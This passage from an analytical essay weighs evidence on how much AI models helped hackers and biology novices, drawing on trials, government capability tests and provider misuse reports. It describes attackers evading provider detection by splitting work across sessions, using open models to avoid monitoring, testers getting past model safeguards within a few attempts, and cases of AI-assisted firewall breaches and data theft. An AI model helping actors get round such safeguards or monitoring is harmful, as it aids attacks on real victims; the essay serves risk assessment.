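Weighting can also fail if the analyst has measured the wrong thing. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers recorded people's language proficiency but not their age. A New Yorker may be much older than someone in Los Angeles with the same proficiency, and if age determines how people respond to the treatment, the results for each level of proficiency won't carry over from one city to the other. The sophistication grades that Claude gave to banned accounts are a similar stand-in for skill. An attacker who earned a high grade with the model's help may have little in common with an undetected attacker who would have earned the same grade alone.

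Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers are more willing to list threats to a conclusion than to state the assumptions that would justify it. Here, the average uplift in the case files carries over to all misusers if either uplift or the chance of detection doesn't vary with skill. Anyone who uses that average as an estimate for misusers in general should be prepared to defend at least one of these assumptions.

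### Does detection really favour the weak?

Providers probably catch weak attackers more easily, though this is an informed judgement and not based on measured detection rates. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that overt malicious intent is often evidence that an actor is "not all that sophisticated", since such people commit their dangerous acts in plain sight, while more sophisticated actors can get help through conversations that look innocent. The remark is about biology, where the same work can often serve a vaccine or a weapon, but the weapons developers elsewhere in the report also hid their aims, by splitting their work across many sessions. Skilled attackers can also avoid the provider altogether. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on where defenders get their information, points out that attackers who run downloadable models on their own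 machines don't appear in providers' logs. Other sources don't fill the gap very well, because sophisticated attackers rarely share information on underground forums, and investigators find it hard to tell from the traces of an attack whether AI was involved.

The gap in detection rates may be much smaller than the example's 20 to 1 ratio. Providers catch some strong attackers, including the Russian espionage actor, whose operation covered more than 20 target organisations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners among the company's sources of cases, and tips like the ones Microsoft gave OpenAI don't depend on a group being careless with a chatbot. If such leads raised the detection rate for strong attackers from 2% to 10%, 40 mundane cases would be worth noticeably more as evidence, as the table shows.

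Choosing which cases to publish can have the opposite effect from detection. If the provider in the example favoured notable cases, as Anthropic does, and published every strong attacker it caught but only one in ten of the weak ones, the published cases would contain two strong attackers for every 36 weak ones. In World B, forty cases drawn from that set would all be mundane only about 12% of the time, so seeing forty mundane cases should raise the reader's belief in World A to about 90%. Mundane cases are therefore better evidence of low uplift when a provider publishes its most alarming cases than when it publishes a random selection. This only works if the provider can recognise the alarming cases, and it adds nothing if no strong attacker was caught.

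### What the example leaves open

None of this shows that World B is the real one. The uplift of 50 for strong attackers is an invented number, and we can't work out what attackers gained from the fact that they are missing from the files. The 40 cases still favour World A slightly. A reader who was 90% confident in World A should end up at about 92%, and one who was 10% confident should end up at about 12%. The two can therefore reasonably go on disagreeing after reading every published case.

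Strong attackers might also gain less than weak ones, because they can already do most of what the model offers. Suppose that in World C, weak attackers gain five breaches and strong attackers gain none. The true average is 4.5, but the average among the people the provider catches is just under 5.0, so the reports would slightly overstate uplift. Forty cases with an uplift of five would occur about 80% of the time in World C, just as often as in World B, so those cases can't help a reader tell whether skilled attackers gain ten times as much as beginners or nothing.

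## Does a skilled attacker gain more from AI than an unskilled one?

Nobody can answer this from the published cases. A few trials provide better evidence, because they compare people of different skill.

AI might help less skilled attackers more than highly skilled ones, a pattern called skill levelling. For example, a chatbot that explains how to scan a network helps a beginner but not a veteran who already knows how. AI might instead help skilled attackers more, because a veteran can spot a plausible but wrong answer, or hand routine work to the model and spend the time on other targets.

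Providers probably catch beginners more easily, so reports of detected misuse overstate the average uplift if AI helps beginners more than skilled attackers, and understate it if the reverse is true.

### Percentage points, ratios and harm

Two analysts can accept the same results and still disagree about who gained more from AI. Suppose a beginner and an expert each attack 100 firms a year. The expert picks richer targets, so a breach by the expert costs the victim £1 million, while one by the beginner costs £10,000.

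| | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without AI | 1% | 50% |
| Success rate with AI | 4% | 60% |
| Gain in percentage points | 3 | 10 |
| Gain as a ratio | 4 times | 1.2 times |
| Extra breaches per year | 3 | 10 |
| Extra damage per year | £30,000 | £10 million |

Although AI narrowed the ratio between the expert's results and the beginner's, the expert gained more than three times as many breaches as the beginner did. It would take about 333 such beginners to add as much damage as one expert.

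Uplift is the number of breaches AI adds, so whether the reports understate it depends on that number rather than on proportional improvement. In World B, the earlier example, strong attackers gained 50 breaches each and weak ones gained five. Suppose the strong attackers would have breached 100 firms each without AI and the weak ones two. AI then multiplied the strong attackers' breaches by 1.5 and the weak attackers' by 3.5. The proportional gap between them narrowed, but the average uplift among caught attackers would still be little more than half the true average.

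### The RAND trial

The most direct evidence on hacking comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation RAND, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had AI tools and the rest did not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

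RAND compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had cybersecurity backgrounds. The study was about attackers below expert level, so the technical group doesn't represent veteran hackers or intelligence services.

Three of the tests were attack chains, which covered a whole attack. AI made no statistically significant difference to completion in most comparisons, at any level of skill. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND calls this "limited evidence" that novices gain more, and suggests that the difference may reflect the skill levelling found in other studies.

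The 13-point gap between the two uplifts is small compared with its likely margin of error. For a rough estimate, suppose the 157 people had split evenly into four groups of about 39 (novices and technical participants, each with and without AI). If between 20% and 80% of each group finished, the margin of error on the gap would be about 25 to 31 points. On those assumptions, the true gap could easily be zero, or technical participants could have gained more.

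Among participants in RAND's study who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these results were not statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret, because AI can change who finishes. Suppose two out of ten novices finish without AI, in four hours each. With AI, those two finish in two hours each, and three others who would have failed finish in six. AI has helped all five, but the average finishing time has risen from 4 hours to 4.4. Comparing only those who finish can therefore understate how much AI helped, particularly in a group where it enabled many more people to finish.

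Even if both speed figures were accurate, they wouldn't show that novices gain more breaches. An experienced attacker who is short of time and breaches 20 firms a year could breach 28 by working 1.4 times faster, while a beginner who breaches one would breach about two by working 2.2 times faster.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. RAND describes this as "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going, rather than simply improving their performance at every step. An experienced attacker needs neither, so this kind of help should narrow the gap between novices and experts. It might also matter more outside a trial, where a discouraged beginner can give up.

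Refusals reduced what participants got from the models. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards on, and an attacker with an unrestricted model would have lost less time to refusals.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

Nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. When almost nobody in either group can do a task, the groups get similar scores even if one of them had useful help. Statisticians call this a floor effect.

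Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of finishing a hard chain from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold improvement. If 40 novices try it with AI and 40 without, there is about a 64% chance that nobody in either group finishes, and the researchers would record zero uplift. RAND's results on the harder chains show that these models did not make difficult attacks easy for most participants, but reveal very little about smaller gains or about what a more skilled person could have done with the same models.

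A task can also be too easy to show uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab to make bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion about uplift. The researchers judged the procedure too easy to reveal a difference between the groups, because volunteers without AI could mostly complete it, though staff had helped people who got stuck. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI.

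Task difficulty can even determine whether AI appears to level skill or multiply it. In a simple model of a test, a person's chance of success depends on the gap between their skill and the difficulty of the task:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − skill))

Suppose a novice has a skill of 0, an expert has a skill of 3, and AI adds 1 to each. The easy task in the table has a difficulty of 0 and the hard task a difficulty of 4.

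| Task | Person | Without AI | With AI | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Novice | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| Easy | Expert | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| Hard | Novice | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| Hard | Expert | 27% | 50% | 23 |

With the same help from AI, the novice gains far more than the expert on the easy task and far less on the hard one. RAND's gap of 18 points to 5 came from its easiest chain. If many of the technical participants could have finished that chain without AI, they had little room to improve, and the gap would be poor evidence that AI helps skilled people less.

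Some of RAND's researchers later gave the same challenges to newer models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and execute commands by itself, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the original trial had used their models as chatbots and had up to eight hours for the challenges. The researchers gave Claude Code simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

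On these challenges, a beginner with a 2026 agent could probably match a technical user. That would be a very large levelling effect, although researchers ran the agent and no novices took part. The result doesn't show how much experts gain, because the challenges have become too easy to measure it. The systems attacked also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect an attack and respond, and an attacker's skill might matter more against them.

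### Novices in a biology lab

The largest laboratory trial of this kind also had a floor effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers used to block dangerous requests.

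In the group with AI, 5.2% (four people) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. A difference of one person is too small to show that AI was a disadvantage. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% in the AI group and 18.8% in the internet group. Given the internet group's actual rate, they estimate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

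At cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the group without AI succeeded, rates high enough for a difference to show. The gap narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the workflow, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most plausible reading, but AI may have somewhat lowered novices' chance of success or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it warrants more caution than the planned comparison.

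The trial tested only novices, using models from mid-2025. The researchers found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect on cell culture. But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, so they were only comparing beginners with slightly different levels of experience.

Some of the failures in the trial suggest that experts could have gained more from AI. In a DNA assembly task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with AI requested their materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas an expert can discard bad advice and use the rest. This remains a hypothesis because the trial included no experts, who may also gain little if they don't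 need the advice.

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

The study shows that AI let novices do some work that previously required training. It does not prove that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, because the experts in the comparison had no AI. With it, they might have regained the same lead or a larger one. The models also often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. A more skilled user might have gotten more from them.

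### Trials that included experts

Two trials from 2024 gave AI to experts, although both used models that are now well out of date. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 volunteers at Meta. Half were experts in offensive security (testing systems by attacking them), and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a different one of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B model.

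With the model, the inexperienced group completed 22% more phases of the attack and saved about nine minutes per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with it and saved less than two minutes per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant. One expert complained that the model reduced efficiency "by trying to be more helpful than it needed to be".

The figures suggest skill levelling, but the order of the sessions may explain part of the effect. Everyone worked without AI for the first hour, then could apply what they had learned in the second hour, when they had AI. Beginners probably had more to learn from the first hour than experts did. If so, the effect of practice would look like an extra benefit of AI for beginners. Wan and colleagues list this kind of learning as a possible distortion, along with time pressure in the AI session, which would have had the opposite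 effect.

In the biology trial, by contrast, experts gained more from AI than students did. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level on written questions about making biological threats. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students.

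These differences were not statistically significant either, and OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of the model that would answer dangerous questions. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology, or because their model answered more of their questions. OpenAI also warned against comparing the groups, because its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

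Both patterns appeared in that one trial. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 matched experts without it, a result that people describe as levelling. On average, though, the experts gained more points than the students.

### Evidence from a hacking competition

More recent data suggest that AI helps skilled teams more than less skilled ones. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes results from a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking challenges. Of 1,078 teams, 120 used AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves. Across all teams, those with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as those without. Among elite teams, the ratio reached 4.1, while less skilled teams had weaker results.

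Those ratios imply an even wider gap in the number of tasks, since elite teams presumably complete more of them to begin with. But the competition wasn't a randomised trial, so the teams with AI may have differed from the others in ways that also helped them win. Only 120 teams used AI, and the elite group among them was probably small. If Hack The Box identified elite teams by their results in the competition, a middling team that did very well because of AI would count as elite, and AI would appear to help elite teams most. TechIntelPro's *Hack The Box* (2026), a summary of the same data, apparently puts the strongest effect among mid-level operators, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more skill brings more benefit.

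### Expert judgements by type of attacker

Murray and colleagues estimated uplift for attackers at five levels, from OC1, which covers amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In their estimates, neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently gained more from AI. The largest increase in risk from the AI of late 2025 was for OC1 phishing, because models could already write personalised emails and gather information about targets. The estimated risk from OC5 espionage fell because small decreases in several factors combined into a large one.

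Nine human experts estimated uplift for only one scenario, in which OC3 attackers use ransomware against small firms. A Claude model playing five different experts estimated it for the other eight, and one human expert checked those estimates for implausible values. The comparison between attacker levels therefore depends on the model's estimates. In the one scenario that both assessed, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were much higher than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as high.

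The fall in espionage risk is especially doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead state hackers and slow them down, but acknowledged that the hackers could limit this problem. The experts also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even where they expected little change. The scenarios also differ in the type of attack. Amateurs were phishing and states were writing malware that changes its own form, so the amateurs may have gained more because language models are good at writing emails.

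The pattern might change as AI improves. In a scenario about sabotaging large infrastructure, simulated experts judged that current AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to complete every benchmark task probably could. A model less knowledgeable than an expert can still teach a beginner, which narrows the skill gap between them. Once the model can do something the expert finds difficult, the expert gains too, and may be better able to use its output. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes a similar case for biology, where agents could make specialised tools accessible to novices and help experts test far more designs.

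### How far the results apply to experts

The two 2024 trials are reasonable evidence that the chatbots of the time did not transform what an expert could do in a few hours. They don't rule out a useful gain, because both were too small to detect anything but large effects. They also don't cover the agents of 2026. Results from novices are a poor way to fill that gap, because experts are most likely to differ from novices in how they handle the problems that held novices back, such as not recognising a wrong answer.

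The trials also did not measure how many victims a person could attack at once over several months, a kind of uplift that may matter most to skilled attackers. Researchers gave each participant a fixed set of tasks and measured how many they completed, how well or how quickly. An expert who gains nothing on any single break-in might still run five times as many, particularly with good scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out many steps in sequence. Anthropic considers the scaffolding that attackers build to be one of the more durable signs of a higher-risk actor.

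For simple attacks, the evidence slightly favours the view that the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 help less skilled people more, at least in proportional terms and among people below expert level. This result is too narrow to correct the misuse reports, because that would require an estimate of how many more breaches strong attackers achieve with AI, and no trial has produced one so far.

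## What could the models of the time do in expert hands, and what else held attackers back?

Experts have also tested the models directly. If they got a model to do far more than caught attackers did with it, the model's limits can't explain why those attackers achieved so little. A model's capability ceiling is the most that anyone could get out of it.

A model's best test score is a minimum estimate of what it can do, because a better tester might have got more out of it. One strong result can therefore rule out the explanation that a particular model's limits held attackers back, while a weak result only makes that explanation more likely. But strong capabilities don't prove high uplift, because a skilled attacker may be able to do the same work alone.

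### Why the dates have to match

A model's success in 2026 doesn't show what attackers could have done in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At those rates, testing a leading model a year after a misuse case would overstate the length of task the attacker's model could handle by a factor of about three to six.

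The publication date of a misuse report can also mislead, because some of its cases may be older than the models available by then. Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026 (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*), so tests of it don't apply to the earliest cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which go back to December 2025. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, so tests of those models don't show what capabilities the hackers in its report had but didn't use.

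### Tests and misuse reports, year by year

Most of the dated tests come from AISI. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a test system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) ranks tasks by the experience a person would need, from apprentice level (less than a year) to expert level (usually ten years or more). AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one with 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

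| Year | Expert-run tests | Misuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AISI: just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks early in the year | OpenAI in October: no "meaningful breakthroughs" in making malware |
| 2025 | AISI: 50% of apprentice-level tasks, and the first successes at expert level | OpenAI in October: attackers working faster, without new capabilities. Google in November: new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations |
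| 2026 | AISI: Opus 4.6 averages 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview finishes all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts in April | Google in February: no breakthroughs by government-backed groups. Anthropic, for December 2025 to August 2026: single operators running campaigns against many victims |

The 2024 test scores mostly support the explanation that weak models held attackers back. In May, UK AISI reported tests of five models already in public use. The best of them solved more than half of a set of high-school-level challenges but failed at most kinds of university-level challenge. Two of the models also attempted software tasks that would take an expert more than four hours, and completed none. In November, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that the model scored 36% on another set of challenges, these at apprentice level, compared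 with 29% for the best of three other models. A model that failed most beginner-level tasks could probably do little for a state hacking group except save it time.

The closest match between a test and a misuse report comes from Google, whose experts got a result from a 2024 Gemini model that Google had not seen any attacker get. In early October 2024, an AI agent run by Google's security researchers found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google Project Zero (2024) called it the agent's first real-world vulnerability, and SQLite's developers fixed it the day they heard about it. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to SC Media. Three months later, Google reviewed how threat actors had been using Gemini and found productivity gains but no novel capabilities.

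This is evidence against the explanation that weak models held attackers back, but it comes from only one software flaw. The researchers had built the agent's tools and given it an earlier SQLite flaw as a starting point, so the result partly reflects their skill. The banned users may also have had different versions of Gemini than the researchers did.

Better tools made a large difference to another model from 2024. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University had six models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, attack ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Without special tools, no model completed an attack, and only Sonnet 3.5 stole even a single file. With an expert-built toolkit that handled much of the technical detail, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more.

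The networks had no active defences, and the researchers had designed some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. The model is a fair match for the misuse of 2024, but the toolkit is not, because the full paper dates from 2025. Still, a group with the skill to build a similar toolkit could have got far more from Sonnet 3.5 than it achieved unaided, as the actor-limited explanation would predict. Such a group might also have been able to break into the networks by hand.

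By 2025, models' scores on AISI's apprentice-level tasks had risen nearly fivefold since early 2024, but OpenAI reached almost the same conclusion about misuse in October 2025 as it had in February 2024. If the models' limits were the only thing keeping misuse modest, some of that improvement should have appeared in the cases. However, the improvement might not have changed OpenAI's conclusion, because OpenAI was mostly looking for new techniques, and many people can already do apprentice-level tasks.

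The models of 2025 also had clear limits. They rarely got through the later stages that AISI tested in one of its ranges. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, had an 80% success rate under restricted test conditions on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A model like that could help with many parts of an attack but probably couldn't run a long attack alone. The 2025 tests are therefore consistent with both explanations, weak attackers and weak models.

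For 2026, Opus 4.6 is a better comparison than Mythos Preview, because the hackers in Anthropic's report used Opus and smaller models. Opus 4.6 could get through much of a simulated attack without finishing it. Some attackers got a lot out of models in this range. In one data theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Given such cases, it is no longer obvious that experts got much more from the models than the attackers did.

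### Do the tests exaggerate what attackers could do?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a risk assessment has to consider whether attackers would use a capability and how much harm would follow, as well as a model's test score. One of their examples is phishing. ChatGPT could write fluent emails from its release in November 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre found no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's count rose gradually until March 2023, then fell suddenly when a company that gave away web domains stopped doing so. The supply of domains seems to have limited attackers more than the ability to write emails did.

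These counts are weak evidence about uplift because they don't show whether each email became more convincing or cheaper to produce. But they do show that a model can be good at one part of an attack without making the whole attack much more common.

AISI's ranges have a similar weakness, because they leave out some of what makes a real attack hard. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. If real networks are much harder to attack than test networks, the test conditions may explain some of the gap between what experts and caught attackers achieved. Attackers could then have been limited by their models, even where testers got impressive results.

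But tests can also understate what a model can do, especially when testers don't give it enough time or good enough tools. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, two of them in cybersecurity. They allowed between ten and a thousand times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as such tests usually do. On several sets, including the cybersecurity ones, scores kept rising well past the usual limits. Newer models generally made better use of the larger allowance, so ordinary tests may understate their abilities most. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can get out of the models.

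Better scaffolding has a similar effect. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffolding, which raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points and cut the tokens needed to reach a given level of performance to about 13% of the original number. An attacker who put in the same effort could expect some of the same benefit, but one who just typed questions into a chatbot would get none.

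AISI's range tests also leave the model to work alone. According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that lose track of an operation or can't recover from simple errors unless a person steps in, which a skilled attacker could do. Suppose a model succeeds at each of 32 steps 95% of the time, and any failure ends the attack. It will finish about 19% of its attempts, whether it works alone or with a beginner who can't repair failures. If a skilled operator can repair half of the failures, the success rate at each step rises to 97.5%, and the pair will finish about 44% of attempts. Real steps aren't equally hard or independent, but a test of the model alone wouldn't measure this advantage.

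Which of these errors matters more depends on the task, and they don't simply cancel out. A flaw in SQLite is the same flaw whether a tester or an attacker finds it, so results on finding flaws in real software should carry over fairly well to attacks. Results from an undefended network are much weaker evidence about attacks on a defended company.

### Causes that belong to neither explanation

Misuse can also stay modest when both the attacker and the best models are capable. Safeguards may stop the model from helping. The attacker may be using an older or weaker model, may not have adopted AI yet, or may be earning enough from easy attacks.

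Safeguards were probably a minor obstacle for experts in 2024. The models in the May 2024 tests refused most openly harmful questions, but AISI could get an answer to almost every question within five attempts using basic methods. By 2025, some systems' safeguards were much harder to get past. In tests, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the biological safeguards on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Safeguards were often much weaker outside biology, so they are a better explanation for modest biological misuse than for modest hacking.

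Safeguards also affect people differently according to skill. RAND's participants lost time to refusals, and a beginner may give up where an expert would find another way to ask. Safeguards may therefore cause part of what looks like an unskilled attacker's failure to use a model well. But when Lukošiūtė and Swanda put realistic hacking questions to leading models, the models usually complied but were only moderately accurate, so their own ability limited them more than refusals did.

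An attacker who wants to avoid both safeguards and monitoring can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify. But according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, leading open models trailed closed ones by six to ten months on hacking tests through most of 2025, and recent ones trail by four to seven. An attacker who downloaded a new open model in October 2025 would therefore have had roughly the capability of a closed model from between December 2024 and April 2025. No model that AISI tested could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. The attacker's results would have reflected the limits of the open model rather than those of the best model on sale.

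Adoption also takes time, because attackers have to notice that a new model is better, learn to use it, and build tools around it. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, and ready-made software for it was publicly available. If a method takes months to spread, cases from the first few months after a model's release reveal little about the model. However, the models also improved over those months, so this example can't show how much of the delay was due to slow adoption.

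Finally, attackers may not need better tools. Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe a decade of research, spanning thousands of papers, on altering images so that computer vision systems misread them. They found no documented case of criminals using the technique's more technical forms to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera tend to do something simpler, like wearing a mask.

Some attackers may have kept to simple uses of AI because learning harder ones would have lost them money. Suppose an attacker earns £5,000 a week by trying stolen passwords and could earn £6,000 a week by using AI to find new flaws, after four weeks of learning how. Learning would cost £20,000 in lost income, and the attacker would need 20 weeks at the higher rate to earn it back. An attacker who expects to lose their AI account before then has good reason to stay with passwords and use the model to write emails. The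 uplift really is low in that case, but it could rise if companies made stolen passwords useless, even if neither the model nor the attacker improved.

### An expert with access only to weaker models

Anthropic's bird flu case shows how safeguards and an older model can keep uplift low when neither main explanation applies. In May 2026, the company found that a researcher was using Claude from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The research could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, but could also help someone create one. Anthropic describes the people in these cases as working scientists and does not claim they meant harm.

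The researcher worked in a credible institution and was not a weak actor. Over several weeks, they exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, using it to draw on the scientific literature, plan studies, analyse data, prioritise experiments, and edit drafts.

Anthropic uses classifiers to block high-risk biological research on its more capable models, so all of the work took place on models in the company's weakest class. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it, then moved to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the uplift to be "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design", and substantially lower than a more capable model would have provided.

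"Clerical" is a surprising word for help with designing studies. Anthropic based its judgement partly on a detailed review of the messages and partly on the limits of what the two models could do. That makes it plausible that the uplift was limited, but the baseline is still an estimate, and Anthropic did not see what the researcher could have done with a better model. Anthropic also has an interest in finding that its safeguards worked.

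There is some evidence that a stronger model would have done more. In another case from the same report, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour, including its central hypothesis and statistical plans, and the classifiers did not block the request. This was more than clerical help, though writing an application is not the same as carrying out the research.

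If Anthropic is right, the bird flu researcher had enough skill to benefit from a better model, and the result was modest because safeguards on the company's better models led the researcher to use Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were too limited to help more. If Anthropic had published only its low estimate of uplift, without naming the models, readers could easily have concluded from the case that AI had little to offer an expert.

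## What do cases show where the attacker's own skill is known?

In the bird flu case, the researcher's job was good evidence of skill. Investigators seldom have such good evidence about a hacker, but in a handful of cases they know enough to compare the attacker's skill without AI, the model the attacker used, and what the model added.

If misuse has been modest because the models were weak, skilled attackers should have got little from them too. Skilled attackers should instead have got far more than unskilled ones from similar models if the cause was weak attackers.

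### An attacker who got into 600 firewalls

The clearest case of an unskilled attacker comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably a criminal working alone or in a small group, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between a network and the internet. These had weak passwords and login pages that anyone online could reach, so the attacker didn't need to exploit a flaw in the devices.

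AWS calls the attacker "unsophisticated" and rates their skill as "low-to-medium" in its detailed assessment. The attacker had left plans, notes, victims' data and source code on an unprotected server, so investigators could see much more than a provider sees in chat logs. AI had written much of this material, which makes it an unreliable guide to the attacker's own skill. The notes also recorded the attacker's failures, which reveal more about that skill.

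The attacker mostly failed against better-defended targets. They tried to exploit several known software flaws, but the victims had fixed them or ran versions the flaws did not affect. In their final assessment of one confirmed victim, the attacker rated the most important systems as well protected. The AI tools produced accurate commands, but the attacker could not adapt when conditions differed from the plan or work out why an attack had failed. They moved on to easier targets instead.

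Some of those failures are weak evidence about skill, because even an expert can't exploit a flaw that the victim has fixed. The failures to adapt are better evidence for the actor-limited explanation, since an expert with the same AI-written plans might have got the failed attacks to work. They also show that the models couldn't make up for what this attacker didn't know. The attacks might have succeeded with either a more skilled attacker or better models.

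AWS believes the attacker reached a scale that would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the tools, a collection of scripts in several programming languages that would normally suggest a well-resourced group of developers. It is less clear that breaking into 600 firewalls would have needed such a team, because ordinary software could try common passwords on thousands of devices long before chatbots existed. Some of the firewalls also seemed to belong to the same organisation, so there were probably fewer than 600 victims. The uplift may have been greater inside the victims' networks, where the attacker took complete databases of login credentials. Someone who can run standard tools but not much else might have struggled to get that far without AI.

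The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which AWS did not name. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* reports that a separate investigation by Hunt.io identified DeepSeek and Claude. Each name covers models of very different ability, so we can't tell from the names alone how much more an expert could have got from the same tools.

### A lone hacktivist with 42 targets

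Another lone attacker seems to have got further against individual targets. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, whom it tracks as GTG-50029. That spring, the hacktivist attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. They stole records of party donors and members, and built a dark web search site where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement.

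The hacktivist used Claude throughout, and ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. They worked with Claude to develop and debug an exploit for the undocumented WordPress flaw in a single session, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. According to Anthropic, one person built the entire search platform.

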